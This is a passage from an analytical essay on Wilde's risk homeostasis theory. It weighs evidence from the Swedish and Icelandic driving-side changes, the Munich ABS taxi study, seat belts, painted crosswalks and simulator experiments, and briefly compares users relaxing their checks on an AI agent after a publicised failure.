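Iceland looks like a second, very small confirmation. It had about 24 fatal accidents a year from 1965 to 1967, and 7 in 1968. If such accidents happen independently at the earlier rate, a year with 7 or fewer should occur less than once in 10,000 years, so something other than chance probably reduced the number.

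The dates make it less clear that the new side of the road caused the lull in fatal accidents. Þórðarson lists a gap of 128 days without a fatal accident, from 9 April to 15 August 1968, but the first 47 of those days came before the change. At the earlier rate, about three fatal accidents would be expected in 47 days, so having none would be lucky but not extraordinary. Publicity may also have made Icelanders careful before the change, which would fit an explanation based on fear better than one based on the unfamiliar road itself.

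The gap also accounts for only about half of the shortfall in accidents. The rest of the year had 7 fatal accidents, compared with an expected total of about 16. Iceland's low total therefore wasn't just the result of one very quiet summer. A full explanation would have to include when the rest of the reduction occurred, which the annual total doesn't show.

### Learning without a fixed target

If Wilde is right about the fear, and the speed limits and volunteers made no difference, the events show that people can overestimate a danger, take more care as a result, and relax when they learn that it is smaller than they thought. This would support two links in Wilde's loop, from perceived risk to behaviour and from experience back to perceived risk.

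Ordinary learning predicts the same thing. Someone who hears that a restaurant has made people ill may avoid it for a few months and go back when friends eat there safely. Their behaviour changes because their opinion of the restaurant does, and they need not be restoring a fixed amount of risk.

The return of deaths to roughly their old level also does not distinguish full cancellation from no response at all. The extra danger from driving on the right came mostly from unfamiliarity, so once people had learned the new rule, the same behaviour was presumably about as dangerous as before the change. The intrinsic gain was then close to zero, and deaths should have returned to their old level whatever the value of f.

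Showing that f is -1 requires a real, lasting safety gain and harm that still returns to its original level. Better brakes might provide such a gain, as might an AI system that permanently makes fewer mistakes. The change of driving side instead created a temporary danger.

Driving on the right did, however, give most Swedish drivers a better view for overtaking, which might have been a lasting safety gain. Most cars already had the steering wheel on the left, so when traffic kept to the left, the driver sat beside the kerb and had a poor view past the vehicle in front. If deaths still returned to their old trend, perhaps drivers cancelled that gain. Baldwin reports that the Swedish authorities thought the better view might lead drivers to overtake at higher relative speeds.

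But the new position also made it harder to see vehicles coming up to overtake, so the authorities recommended outside mirrors. Without an estimate of the net gain, we can't calculate how much of it drivers' behaviour cancelled. The gain may have been too small to show up in the national figures.

### Caution after a publicised AI failure

A similar pattern could easily appear with AI. After newspapers report that a company's agent deleted important files, users elsewhere might check their own agents' work more, but a few months later most of them might be checking as little as before. This could look like risk homeostasis.

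The invented agent from earlier causes harm in 2 of every 1,000 unreviewed actions, and its user leaves 100 actions a day unreviewed. After the news story, the user cuts this to 40, and harm falls from 0.20 to 0.08 incidents a day. As attention to the story fades, the user goes back to 100 and harm returns to 0.20. Harm has followed much the same course as Swedish road deaths, but the agent never became safer, so there was no safety gain to cancel.

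Now suppose that the developer responds to the story by permanently halving the failure rate. If the user again drifts back to 100 unreviewed actions, the extra caution has faded completely, but the whole gain from the fix remains. An operator who saw only that staff had stopped their extra checks might wrongly conclude that the staff had undone the fix.

The pattern would be some evidence that reliance depends on how dangerous people think a system is, and that a scare makes them more careful only temporarily. But an operator may also require approvals for a few weeks after a failure, much as Sweden lowered its speed limits, and some users may stop using the agent for a while. Either could reduce harm without any change in perceived risk, so a test that changes users' beliefs but not the system would be more informative.

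Users may also become less cautious without having learned the true risk. Swedish drivers got some feedback every day, at least from near misses, but a user who stops checking an agent's work may stop finding its mistakes and could take the lack of bad news as a sign that the agent is safe.

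## What the Munich taxicab study shows

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) are a better test of Wilde's theory than a change of driving side, because they improve a car permanently and drivers can feel them working. Without ABS, hard braking can lock the wheels, making them slide instead of rolling. If the front wheels lock, the driver can't steer, and if the rear wheels lock, the car may spin. ABS senses when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies its brake many times a second.

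ABS works very well on test tracks. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), an evaluation for the American road safety agency, describes tests in which drivers made 494 straight-line emergency stops with ABS on, and the vehicle never slewed round. With ABS off, it slewed in 72 of 88 stops on one very slippery surface. ABS typically shortened stops by 5% on dry concrete and 14% on ordinary wet roads. It lengthened them by 28% on gravel, where locked wheels push up a heap of stones that helps stop the car.

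Evans's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* cites a 1986 German prediction that fitting ABS to every car in the country could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. The prediction was based on crash records of cars without ABS and did not account for changes in driving, so it is an estimate of the intrinsic safety gain.

### 747 accidents

In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) describe a study of Munich taxi drivers that tested a hypothesis taken directly from Wilde's theory, that ABS should not reduce accidents in the long run. They and G. M. Wurm randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without ABS. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

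Wilde's book *Target Risk* (1994) gives a total of 747 accidents over the three years. The taxis with ABS had a slightly higher accident rate than the others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, Pfafferott also reports "rather more" accidents with ABS at the same mileage and under similar driving conditions.

The mix of accidents did change. According to *Target Risk*, taxis with ABS had somewhat fewer than their share of the accidents that were the taxi driver's fault, and clearly more than their share of the others. Wilde could say that careless driving exposes people to other drivers' mistakes. But the explanation could also be mechanical, because a taxi with ABS may stop on a wet street in less distance than the car behind needs. That car may then hit the taxi, and the other driver will get the blame.

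American crash data contain this pattern. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans studied two-car collisions in five states and found that on wet roads, ABS reduced the risk of running into the car in front by about 32% and increased the risk of being hit from behind by about 30%. The standard errors are 8 and 14 percentage points, so the second figure is quite uncertain. If the same thing happened in Munich, the intrinsic gain would have been smaller than the 10 to 15% predicted for a country where every car had ABS, because most of the surrounding traffic had ordinary brakes. The taxi drivers would then have had less of a gain to cancel.

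### How the drivers behaved

*Target Risk* also reports that researchers hid sensors in ten taxis with ABS and ten without, and found that the ABS taxis braked extremely hard more often. Careless driving could explain this, but ABS also lets a car slow down more sharply in the same emergency, so the sensors might have recorded some of the difference even if the drivers had behaved identically.

The observations from inside the taxis are harder to explain without risk compensation. Observers posed as passengers on 113 trips without knowing which kind of brakes each taxi had. They found that drivers with ABS took corners more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately, merged less smoothly and got into more conflicts with other traffic. ABS does not make a car wander in its lane, so these drivers were probably taking less care.

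The evidence on speed is weaker. Taxis with ABS were significantly faster at only one of four measuring points. If ABS had no effect on speed and the four measurements were independent, at least one would still look significant nearly one time in five.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways the drivers compensated for ABS, including paying less attention because they felt safer and, under certain conditions, overestimating how safe they were. According to Evans, the drivers' care on snow and ice fell by more than the advantage of ABS justified.

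Inattention and overconfidence have different implications for Wilde's theory. A driver who relaxes because the brakes are better may end up with about as much risk as before, but one who overestimates the brakes on ice takes more risk than intended, which Wilde's feedback loop should then correct. *Target Risk* reports that in a fourth year of data, taxis with ABS still had more accidents on slippery roads than taxis without it. Either the correction was very slow or the drivers were learning little from accidents about the limits of their brakes.

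### Were the accidents less severe?

Wilde regards the study as a case of full cancellation. He writes in the ILO Encyclopaedia that the taxis with ABS had no fewer accidents and that their drivers were more careless. Evans agrees that the number of accidents did not change, but he puts f between -1 and 0, which means partial cancellation. He says that the crashes ABS apparently caused were less severe than those it prevented, so total harm fell.

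Suppose each group would have had 100 accidents costing an average of 1,000 marks. ABS prevents 20 accidents that would have cost 1,500 marks each, and the drivers' behaviour adds 20 that cost 500 marks each. There are still 100 accidents, but their total cost falls from 100,000 marks to 80,000. If the intrinsic gain is the 30,000 marks saved by preventing the 20 accidents, f is -1/3.

In this example, the average accident with ABS costs 800 marks instead of 1,000. But *Target Risk* reports that severity did not depend on whether a taxi had ABS. If severity was exactly the same in both groups, Evans must be wrong about the partial gain. If Wilde means only that the difference was not statistically significant, the two accounts are compatible, because a few very expensive crashes can hide a moderate difference in average cost.

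Evans gives no severity figures, and he repeats the claim in almost the same words in his later paper on ABS. He may have inferred severity from the types of crash. Without the figures, the partial safety gain he claims is possible but unproven, and Wilde's claim that drivers cancelled the whole gain is no better established.

### What the study could detect

The accident total is more informative than the severity reports, but it still leaves a wide range of possible effects. If the two groups drove equally far and split the 747 accidents evenly, the ratio of their accident rates would be 1, and the standard error of its logarithm would be √(1/373.5 + 1/373.5), or 0.073. The 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.87 to 1.15, so the data would be compatible with anything from a 13% fall in accidents to a 15% rise.

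A 10% fall in accidents is well inside that range, so an even split would not rule out that a 10% intrinsic gain had survived in full. It would narrowly rule out a 15% fall. The table gives the chance that a study of this size would find a significant fall at the 5% level if ABS did reduce accidents.

| Intrinsic gain | f | True fall in accidents | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
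| 10% | 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 10% | -0.5 | 5% | 10% |
| 15% | 0 | 15% | 60% |
| 15% | -0.5 | 7.5% | 19% |

If drivers had cancelled half of a 10% safety gain, the researchers would have had only a one in ten chance of detecting the remaining 5%. They would have needed about 12,000 accidents for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The taxis with ABS had slightly more accidents, which strengthens the case against a large benefit. If their rate was 5% higher, the interval would run from 0.91 to 1.21 and just exclude a 10% fall. So the study gives moderate evidence that ABS did not produce a safety gain of 10 to 15% in these taxis. It gives much weaker evidence that the gain was zero, and it barely distinguishes f = -1 from f = -0.5.

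Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats accidents as independent. Some drivers have far more accidents than others, and a few bad drivers in one group could shift the result. The German prediction was also about severe crashes. If a tenth of the 747 accidents were severe, or about 75, an even split between the groups would give an interval from 0.64 to 1.57, which would be compatible with ABS preventing a third of severe crashes.

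The accident rate for the company's whole fleet did fall substantially in the fourth year. *Target Risk* reports that the company had started making drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatening to dismiss those with especially bad records. The researchers attributed the fall to this policy, which fits Wilde's view that incentives lower the target level of risk. But the company did not randomly assign drivers to the policy, so another change that year may explain the fall. Drivers facing repair bills also had a reason to settle minor collisions privately, which could lower the recorded accident rate even if they had just as many accidents.

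### Later evidence on driving with ABS

An OECD expert group reviewed the early research in 1990. Pfafferott reproduces its summary, which lists behavioural adaptation to ABS as proven but the overall safety effect as "not proven". That was a fair assessment of the Munich study, which had stronger evidence that driving changed than it had about harm.

Later researchers found some of the same adaptation elsewhere. Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* describes a test-track experiment in which drivers could choose their own speed. After practising with ABS on wet surfaces, they drove slightly faster, and their emergency stops were as long as with standard brakes. The extra speed cancelled the whole improvement in stopping distance, though ABS would still have helped them steer while braking.

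The same article reports observations of 213 taxi drivers on their way to Oslo's airport. Those with ABS followed the vehicle in front significantly more closely than those without. It reports no relationship between ABS and speed, possibly because the traffic was too dense for drivers to go as fast as they liked. Unlike in Munich, the taxis weren't assigned at random, so the drivers with ABS may have differed in other ways. The shorter gaps are evidence of compensation, but they don't show how much of the safety gain it offset.

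NHTSA, the American road safety agency, compared the speeds of cars with and without ABS and found no significant difference at any site or in any road conditions. The average was a little higher with ABS at each site, so ABS may have had a small effect that the study could not detect. Drivers could also compensate without changing their speed, by following more closely or paying less attention.

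### Later evidence on crashes

The Highway Loss Data Institute, an American insurance research group, compared insurance claims for 1991 car models without ABS to claims for the same models in 1992, when they had it. It found no significant difference in the number of claims, about 8 per 100 vehicles, or in their average cost. This at first seemed to support full cancellation, but Kahane and Dang point out that many claims come from low-speed bumps that ABS would be unlikely to affect, and these could hide a benefit in more serious crashes.

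Evans used police records for seven General Motors models that gained ABS. In Texas, the cars with ABS had 579 crashes on wet roads and 3,118 on dry ones, while the older versions without it had 1,219 and 4,865. The ratio of wet-road to dry-road crashes was 26% lower with ABS. Other 1992 models also had a ratio about 10% lower than their 1991 versions, for reasons unrelated to ABS. After correcting for this, Evans attributed an 18% reduction in the ratio to ABS in Texas, and 10% across all five states.

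He also found that ABS cars had a 22% lower relative risk of hitting a pedestrian and a 39% higher relative risk of rolling over, although both estimates are imprecise. These results compare one type of crash with another, so if ABS made people drive faster everywhere, crashes could rise on both wet and dry roads while the ratio between them hardly changed. The results show that ABS alters the mix of crashes, but they aren't enough on their own to calculate f for the total.

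Kahane and Dang come closer to measuring the total effect of ABS on crashes. They compared American crashes from 1995 to 2007 that ABS might affect with those it probably wouldn't, such as crashes in which the vehicle was hit while stationary. They estimate that ABS reduced all crashes by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks and vans. Nonfatal injury crashes fell by about as much as crashes overall. Fatal crashes fell by only 1% for cars, with a 90% interval from a 4% fall to a 2% rise.

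The 6% fall is hard to reconcile with full cancellation. If the intrinsic gain was 10 to 15%, f is between -0.4 and -0.6, so about half of the gain remained. This figure is rough because it combines a German prediction about severe crashes with an American estimate for all crashes. The method would also miss any extra driving, because if ABS encouraged people to go out more often in snow, both groups of crashes would tend to rise together.

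ABS had only a small overall effect on fatal crashes, which looks much more like full cancellation, but the total combines large changes in opposite directions. ABS cut the number of cars in fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals by 13%, but increased fatal run-off-road crashes by 9%, and by 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads.

Either overconfident drivers or the brakes themselves could have caused the extra run-off-road crashes. A car with locked front wheels slides straight ahead even if the driver swerves in panic, whereas a car with ABS follows the steering and may leave the road. Many early owners also pumped the pedal or released it when it vibrated. The American agency interviewed drivers, tested them in a simulator and tracked their everyday driving, and found little evidence that ABS had made them more aggressive. Kahane and Dang still have no convincing explanation for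 the increase.

The change over time also fits Wilde's theory poorly. If people gradually learn that their cars are safer and take more risks, the benefits of ABS should shrink. But the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes was 28% in the early 1990s and only 9% over the longer period, which began as carmakers and the government started teaching people to use ABS. ABS cars also continued to have fewer crashes overall. Wilde could reply that drivers overestimated ABS at first and then corrected themselves, but under his theory that correction should have brought crashes back to their old level.

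### Why the Munich design was strong

Random assignment was the main advantage of the Munich study. German insurance data show higher crash rates for cars with ABS, but Evans suggests that riskier drivers may have chosen to buy it. Pfafferott describes a similar pattern among sporty cars, which have good safety equipment and many accidents. Neither comparison can separate the effect of the equipment from the effect of the drivers who buy it. The Munich drivers did not choose their brakes, so a difference in driving was much more likely to be a result of ABS.

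Unlike hidden door beams, ABS was also noticeable enough for drivers to respond to. They could feel the pedal vibrate and learn that they could still steer while braking hard, and taxi drivers drove enough to get used to it.

The researchers recorded driving as well as accidents, so they had some evidence that the accident rate stayed the same because of drivers' behaviour and not because the brakes were ineffective. But they recorded the driving in 1985 and 1986, after the three years of accident data had ended, so they could not check whether the drivers who became less careful were the ones whose accidents had cancelled the gain.

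## What the wider road evidence says about constant risk

The Munich study covered one taxi fleet and one device, and it could barely distinguish full cancellation from a response half as large. Wilde's claim covers far more than brakes, so one solid exception involving seat belts, tyres or motorways would refute it. To establish one, researchers would have to measure the right kind of harm, wait long enough for people to adapt, and show that people's target level of risk had not changed. Much of the dispute since 1982 has been about whether the known exceptions meet those conditions.

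### Evans's survey

The table gives eight of the 24 comparisons that Evans made in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*.

| Change | What happened | Evans's range for f |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory seat belts | Deaths fell about as much as expected | About 0 |
| Repeal of American motorcycle helmet laws | Deaths rose about as much as expected | About 0 |
| Studded tyres in Sweden | Drivers took a curve faster but kept a larger margin before skidding | -1 to 0 |
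| A car that accelerates faster | Drivers crossed in front of oncoming traffic with less time to spare | -1 to 0 |
| New traffic signals | The types of crash changed but the total did not | -1 |
| Painted crosswalks | Drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians, relative to the number crossing | Below -1 |
| A green light that blinks before it turns yellow | Crashes increased | Below -1 |
| Small cars instead of large ones | Small cars had fewer casualties in crashes with each other than large cars did | Below -1 |

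The acceleration experiment is the easiest to quantify. Evans and a colleague had drivers wait at a junction on private roads and cross in front of an oncoming car at the last moment they were willing to. A more powerful car added half a second to the safety margin, but drivers gave up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting tighter gaps. If safety were proportional to the margin, f would be -0.74. The relationship probably isn't proportional, because losing a tenth of a second matters more when the gap is already tight, so the figure for accidents could be quite different.

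The evidence for other entries is weaker. Evans puts driver education and compulsory vehicle inspections at -1 because nobody has shown that they reduce harm, but a measure that never worked would get the same score. He also lists a Nigerian state where motorcyclist deaths rose from 5 to 18 after a helmet law, though he suspects that better record-keeping might explain the increase.

A driver in a crash between two small cars is 2.35 times as likely to die or suffer serious injury as a driver in a crash between two large ones. Yet crashes between small cars caused 30% fewer casualties than crashes between large ones, relative to the number of cars registered and after correcting for drivers' ages. Taken literally, this gives an f of about -1.2. But people who choose small cars may be more careful to begin with, or may drive less.

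Evans picked these cases from the published research, so we can't use the list to estimate how common each response is. His classifications also involve a lot of judgement, and he calls one group of them "little more than a guess". Still, moving a few entries into a neighbouring range would not bring all 24 to -1.

### Seat belts

Seat belts are probably the hardest case for Wilde's theory to explain. Drivers almost certainly notice them, and a law can get most people to start wearing them at about the same time. A belt also protects only its wearer, so if belted drivers became careless enough to cancel the benefit, they should kill more pedestrians.

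For compulsory belts, Evans estimates that f lies between -0.1 and 0.2, so a law expected to cut deaths by 10% would actually cut them by between 9% and 12%. His main evidence is that deaths fell by about as much as expected from the increase in belt use. Researchers who observed traffic also could not distinguish the driving of people compelled to wear belts from the estimated driving of people who wore none. On a test track, drivers did not consistently change speed when they put a belt on or took it off.

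People who obey a new belt law tend to be safer drivers than those who ignore it, so the law protects many people who were unlikely to crash anyway. Evans allows for this in his calculation, but if his allowance is too large, he will expect too small a fall in deaths and could miss a modest amount of compensation. The error would have to be enormous to hide full cancellation.

*Risk compensation or risk reduction* (2007) uses annual data for American states from 1985 to 2002 to relate belt laws and belt use to death rates among car occupants, pedestrians and motorcyclists. Both occupants and non-occupants became safer. States that passed belt laws may also have been acting on drink-driving, so belts may not be the reason pedestrians became safer. But there is no sign of the extra deaths we would expect if wearing belts made drivers careless.

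Robertson and Pless used similar evidence in their 2002 debate with Wilde. According to Wilde and colleagues' summary, observations in Newfoundland before and after a belt law showed no change in risky driving. Robertson and Pless added that drivers with air bags still fasten their belts, although someone trying to return to a fixed level of risk might be expected to stop. This second point is weaker, because leaving a belt off saves almost no time or effort. A driver who wanted to trade an air bag's protection for some benefit would gain more by speeding.

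Some experiments did find compensation. In the early 1990s, the Dutch researcher Wiel Janssen used an instrumented car and found that people who did not normally wear seat belts drove somewhat faster after they started wearing them. A small increase in speed would probably kill far fewer people than the belts save, so this finding is compatible with an f a little below zero.

Streff and Geller tested the same question with go-karts, in an experiment reviewed in Jackson's *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory* (1991). People drove 15 laps on each of two occasions, with or without a seat belt. Those who put on a belt for the second run improved their lap times the most, as Wilde would expect, but those who took one off did not slow down. Jackson noted that the first group had been unusually slow on its first run, so part of its improvement may have been catching up.

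Adams, one of the dissenters, writes in *Seat belts* that the British belt law "has failed and should be repealed", and accuses an advisory council of ignoring the evidence for risk compensation. The American state data are evidence against this view.

A 2023 study from Israel, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, suggests that a population average can hide different responses. In a year of national ticket records, the three safety systems studied were associated with more speeding tickets, but when the analysis took parking tickets into account, this held only where there were also parking tickets. The researchers interpret parking tickets as a sign that a driver is prone to breaking rules, but they may also be a sign that someone drives a lot, which would produce more speeding tickets without any risk compensation. The study measured speeding tickets rather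 than injuries, so it gives no value for f.

### Painted crosswalks

Herms compared 400 painted crosswalks with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Drivers hit 177 pedestrians on the painted crosswalks, killing 18, and 31 on the unpainted ones, killing 3. The painted crosswalks were busier, but each person crossing on one was still about twice as likely to be hit. Evans thinks the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers correspondingly more careful.

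Herms did not randomly choose which crossings had paint, so the painted ones may have been more dangerous to start with. The intrinsic gain is also unknown, so f is almost meaningless as a number. If the paint should have cut accidents per crossing by 10% and they doubled instead, f would be -11. If it should have cut them by 40%, f would be -3.5.

Jackson defends Wilde by counting risk per minute instead of per crossing. If an accident is twice as likely each time someone uses a painted crosswalk, the risk per minute is still the same as on an unpainted one, provided people take twice as long to cross. He had no measurements, but thought that people run across unpainted crosswalks more often. If it takes 10 seconds to walk across a painted crosswalk 14 metres long, people would have to cross an unpainted one of the same length in 5 seconds for the risk per minute to be equal. That is about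 10 kilometres an hour, a jogging pace, and far from everyone jogs across roads.

The results are also hard to reconcile with Wilde's theory. If pedestrians merely overestimated how much the paint protected them, they should have corrected their mistake through the feedback loop he describes, yet painted crosswalks had a worse safety record than unpainted ones over five years.

### Safer roads and safer decades

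Deaths per kilometre were more than nine times as high on American rural main roads outside the federal aid system as on urban Interstates, the country's main motorways. For all American travel, they were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Evans considers these differences far too large for risk to be constant. In his later book, he reports that the rate fell 94% between 1921 and 2002, or roughly 3% a year.

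Wilde's first reply is that these figures use the wrong denominator, because his theory concerns harm per hour or per head. Switching to an hourly rate makes less difference than it seems. A driver who travels at 90 kilometres an hour on an urban Interstate would have to drive at less than 10 on the rural road to face the same hourly risk. Average speeds would have had to rise tenfold between 1921 and 1988 to keep deaths per hour constant. If they only doubled, deaths per hour fell by about 80%.

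The comparison between roads is nevertheless less damaging to Wilde's theory than the comparison between decades. The theory concerns a population's average risk over a long period, so drivers could be above the average on a rural road and below it on an Interstate. Evans makes a similar observation about junctions, where drivers know that the danger is greater but can't reduce it to the level of an open road. The theory is harder to defend when a government builds a lot of safer roads. Evans estimates that replacing a rural main road with an Interstate reduces the risk of death by 45%, so drivers would have to take much more risk elsewhere to keep the average where it was.

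Wilde's case is stronger if we count deaths per head. He has pointed out that road deaths per head in North America were about the same in 1996 as in 1923. People travelled much further in 1996, so they seem to have cancelled the whole safety gain by travelling more.

But two similar years do not show that the rate was constant in between, and other countries show very different trends. Sweden's rate fell from 16.9 road deaths per 100,000 people in 1965 to fewer than 3 in 2014. Robertson and Pless, in the debate summarised by Wilde and colleagues, report that deaths of American car occupants per distance travelled fell by nearly two-thirds between 1964 and 1990. Even if the distance travelled per person had doubled by 1990, occupant deaths per person would have fallen by about 30%.

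Robertson and Pless attribute 90% of that fall to changes in vehicles. If they are right, engineering produced a large gain that lasted for decades. The exact share is hard to establish because roads, medical care and drinking habits were changing at the same time, but a share below 90% would still support their case.

Wilde's second reply is that one has to allow for the economy, which is sound advice for anyone evaluating a safety measure over a few years. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* cites a rule of thumb, from American data for 1930 to 1982, that the percentage change in road deaths is about two-thirds of the percentage change in industrial production. If production falls by 9% in a recession, deaths should fall by about 6%, and evaluators could wrongly credit a seat-belt law that began that year.

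However, the economy cannot explain the long decline. Industrial production grew enormously over the twentieth century, so the same rule would predict many more deaths. Wilde's seven-country comparison concerns year-to-year variation, and a theory can predict that variation correctly while getting the long-term trend wrong.

His third reply is that people need time to adapt. Jackson reports that Wilde usually expects this to take at least a year, so this is a fair objection to a study that stops after six months. The delay might also seem to explain the long decline, if engineers kept introducing new measures before drivers had fully adapted to the old ones.

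If drivers kept returning to their original level of risk, a steady stream of new safety measures would reduce accidents only modestly unless drivers adapted very slowly. Suppose new measures cut accidents per hour by 3% every year and drivers close half of the gap to the original rate each year. Accidents would level off about 6% below the original rate, where each year's new gain equals the amount that drivers cancel. If drivers closed only a tenth of the gap each year, accidents would still level off about 24% below the original rate. For the theory to explain a fall of 80% or 90%, drivers would have to adapt so slowly that it would make little practical difference to anyone alive when a measure began.

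Wilde can still say that the target itself fell. People may have come to value their lives more as they grew richer, or police and insurers may have made risky driving more expensive. Some of the long decline may well have happened that way. But nobody measured the target in 1921, so the decline is not evidence for this explanation.

### Games and simulators

Jackson says Wilde and his colleagues think only experiments can test the theory reliably, because nobody can measure the total accident loss on real roads. In an experiment, the researcher can count every accident and set the loss from each one.

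Wilde helped run one such experiment in 1985. People pressed a button after a red light came on, and earned more the closer they got to 800 milliseconds. If they were late, they had either a 30% or a 70% chance of a penalty. Risk homeostasis seemed to predict that they would respond earlier when the penalty was more likely, and so lose the same amount. They did respond earlier, but this compensated only partially for the higher risk, and they still lost considerably more. Wilde's group suggested that people cared more about doing well at the task than about the money.

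Veling's results with mental arithmetic were closer to constant risk. People chose how many digits to add in 2, 4 or 8 seconds, with points for correct answers and penalties for mistakes. When they had more time, they attempted longer sums and made mistakes just as often, as Wilde would predict. In a second experiment, Veling varied the set of digits that might appear, and the error rate did not stay constant.

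Jackson wanted a test that resembled driving. He put 24 students in a simulator with the controls of a real car, and each drove four ten-minute sessions. The speed limit was either 40 or 60 kilometres an hour. An accident meant hitting something, running a red light or crossing the centre line three times, and it cost the driver either 50 cents or 2 dollars. The students believed they would earn 5 cents for each second they beat the average time.

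Jackson predicted from Wilde's theory that a higher accident cost would reduce accidents and a lower speed limit would not. Both predictions held. The higher cost roughly halved the number of accidents, and the number of red lights run fell from 1.02 to 0.43 a session. The lower limit made people drive more slowly but did not significantly change how many accidents they had. Jackson suggests that higher limits did not lead his drivers to take more risk, and notes that they cornered no faster and may have steered more attentively.

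Almost any theory would predict the first result, just as it would predict the success of bonuses for safe driving. The effect is also smaller than Wilde's group would have predicted in 1985. To keep their losses constant when accidents cost four times as much, drivers would have to have a quarter as many. They had about half as many, so they lost about twice as much money. Jackson gives several possible reasons, including that drivers disliked accidents even when they lost no money, as he had seen in pilot sessions. If so, the total penalty for an accident, counting both money and dislike, had risen by less than a factor of four.

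The second result would be more distinctive, but the experiment was too small to establish it. The students ran about 70 red lights in their 96 sessions. If these had split evenly between the two speed limits, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two counts would run from about 0.63 to 1.6. The lower limit could therefore have cut red-light running by a third without Jackson detecting it.

Hoyes et al. tested a larger group of 70 drivers in two conditions. In the riskier one, the cars ahead went at 30 to 40 miles an hour instead of 20 to 30, which left less time to overtake before meeting oncoming traffic. Drivers attempted fewer risky overtakes and had significantly fewer collisions with other vehicles. But they also drove faster and followed the car in front more closely, and neither change looks like an attempt to restore their old level of risk.

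A simpler explanation for the fall in collisions is that people have less reason to overtake a faster car, so they may have had fewer chances to crash. Hoyes et al. reply that drivers in this simulator keep wanting to overtake as long as the car ahead is going no faster than 40. They also say that two pilot participants found the condition more hazardous, but that is a very small sample, and drivers did complete fewer overtakes in it. More importantly, under the theory, people can overcompensate or undercompensate at first, so Hoyes et al. admit that "any finding could have been reconciled" with it.

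Researchers can use a simulator to test whether people adjust their behaviour to penalties and hazards, and which behaviours they adjust, but not how they respond to a small chance of dying. A student may care briefly about losing 2 dollars or a little pride, but a driver who fears for her life might behave quite differently, and so might one who hardly thinks about the danger.

Simulators are also unusually favourable to Wilde's theory because they give drivers quick, accurate feedback on accidents. Jackson's drivers ran a red light roughly every 14 minutes and learned after each session how many accidents they had had, whereas most people drive for years on real roads without a serious accident. If people do not return to a constant loss in a simulator, it is hard to see why they would in traffic.

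### A theory that fits everything

Critics responded to Wilde almost immediately. Evans cites eleven papers against the theory, including a 1982 reply by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff, two papers by Frank McKenna, and his own 1986 analysis of accident data, which found "no convincing evidence supporting it and much evidence refuting it". By 1991 he compared the debate to one about whether the earth is flat. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, he complains that the theory kept changing as criticisms accumulated, until it no longer predicted anything observable.

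Later exchanges repeated much of the earlier debate. In 1998, Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams accused Wilde of citing an article about aggressive driving in cars with air bags while omitting the many studies in which air bags reduced driver deaths. The criticism is fair, because more aggressive driving shows that drivers compensate but not how much of the safety benefit remains. Hedlund's 2000 review covered the evidence for and against, and both sides in a later argument about cycle helmets recommended it.

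In 2002, Robertson and Pless argued that people cannot use feedback to keep their risk constant because they so rarely experience its consequences. They also argued that the popularity of lotteries and casinos shows how badly people understand probabilities. People who misunderstand probabilities could still have a target level of risk, but they would find it much harder to stay at that level.

Pless returned to the subject in 2016 with a rebuttal that relied mainly on the long fall in deaths from injury. That fall is strong evidence against universal cancellation but little evidence about whether people compensate in part, a distinction that Pless did not find useful. Pless also dismissed an experiment in which adults who wore a cycle helmet took more risks in a computer game than those who wore a baseball cap, and later acknowledged in *Correction* (2016) that the rebuttal had misquoted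 the paper on that experiment.

The more basic objection is that the theory may be circular. Jackson gives Wilde's own formula:

A = R × H × N

A is the population's total accident loss, R its average target level of risk, H the average number of hours each person is exposed, and N the number of people. Suppose 10,000 people in a town each spend 300 hours a year on the road and their accidents cost 3 million dollars. The formula gives a target of 1 dollar an hour. The next year, the town gets better roads and the cost falls to 2 million. One could say that the theory has failed, or that the target has fallen to 67 cents. If the accident figures are the only evidence for the target, one can always give the second answer, and the formula is true by definition.

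Even Adams, who is sympathetic to Wilde, calls the theory "plausible but untestable" in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, because nobody can measure target levels of risk and no index covers every kind of accident loss. Adams also calls accident statistics a worthless measure of danger, since a road may have few accidents because it frightens people away. This is true, but it also makes it hard to use accident statistics to support the theory.

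Critics often say that the evidence has refuted the theory and also that no evidence could refute it. Both criticisms can be right if they apply to different versions of the theory. TheTestable version, that accidents per hour stay constant, is false. But if accidents per hour are instead said to follow a target that can change at any time and that nobody measures separately, any accident rate would fit the theory.

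### Measuring the target separately

The second version would be testable with a measure of how much risk people accept that doesn't rely on their accident records. The measure should also distinguish accepting a danger from failing to notice it, since both can lead people to drive equally fast.

Jackson describes a 1964 study in which Taylor measured the electrical response of drivers' skin, a sign of arousal, on suburban routes. The rate of responses per minute stayed about the same on roads with different levels of accident risk, because people drove more slowly where there were more hazards. This supports the idea that drivers set their own pace. But arousal could come from effort as well as fear. Constant arousal also doesn't imply constant harm, since drivers might feel equally at ease on two roads when one is several times as deadly.

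A newer method is to ask people directly when a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, becomes too dangerous for them to carry out. *Behind the Wheel of a Truck Simulator*, a 2026 study of driver offences, uses the Vienna Risk-Taking Test, whose designers based it on Wilde's theory. People see each of 24 traffic situations twice, and the second time they press a key when the manoeuvre becomes too dangerous. This gives a score that doesn't depend on accidents, but pressing a key has no consequences. The score also mixes willingness to take risks with the ability to judge them, so researchers would need to ask people separately how likely they thought an accident was.

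With a good measure of this kind, researchers could follow two similar groups of drivers and give one group a safety device known to work. They would need to choose the denominator and the waiting period before looking at the results.

| Target, measured separately | Harm per hour after the waiting period | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Back at its old level | Supports Wilde |
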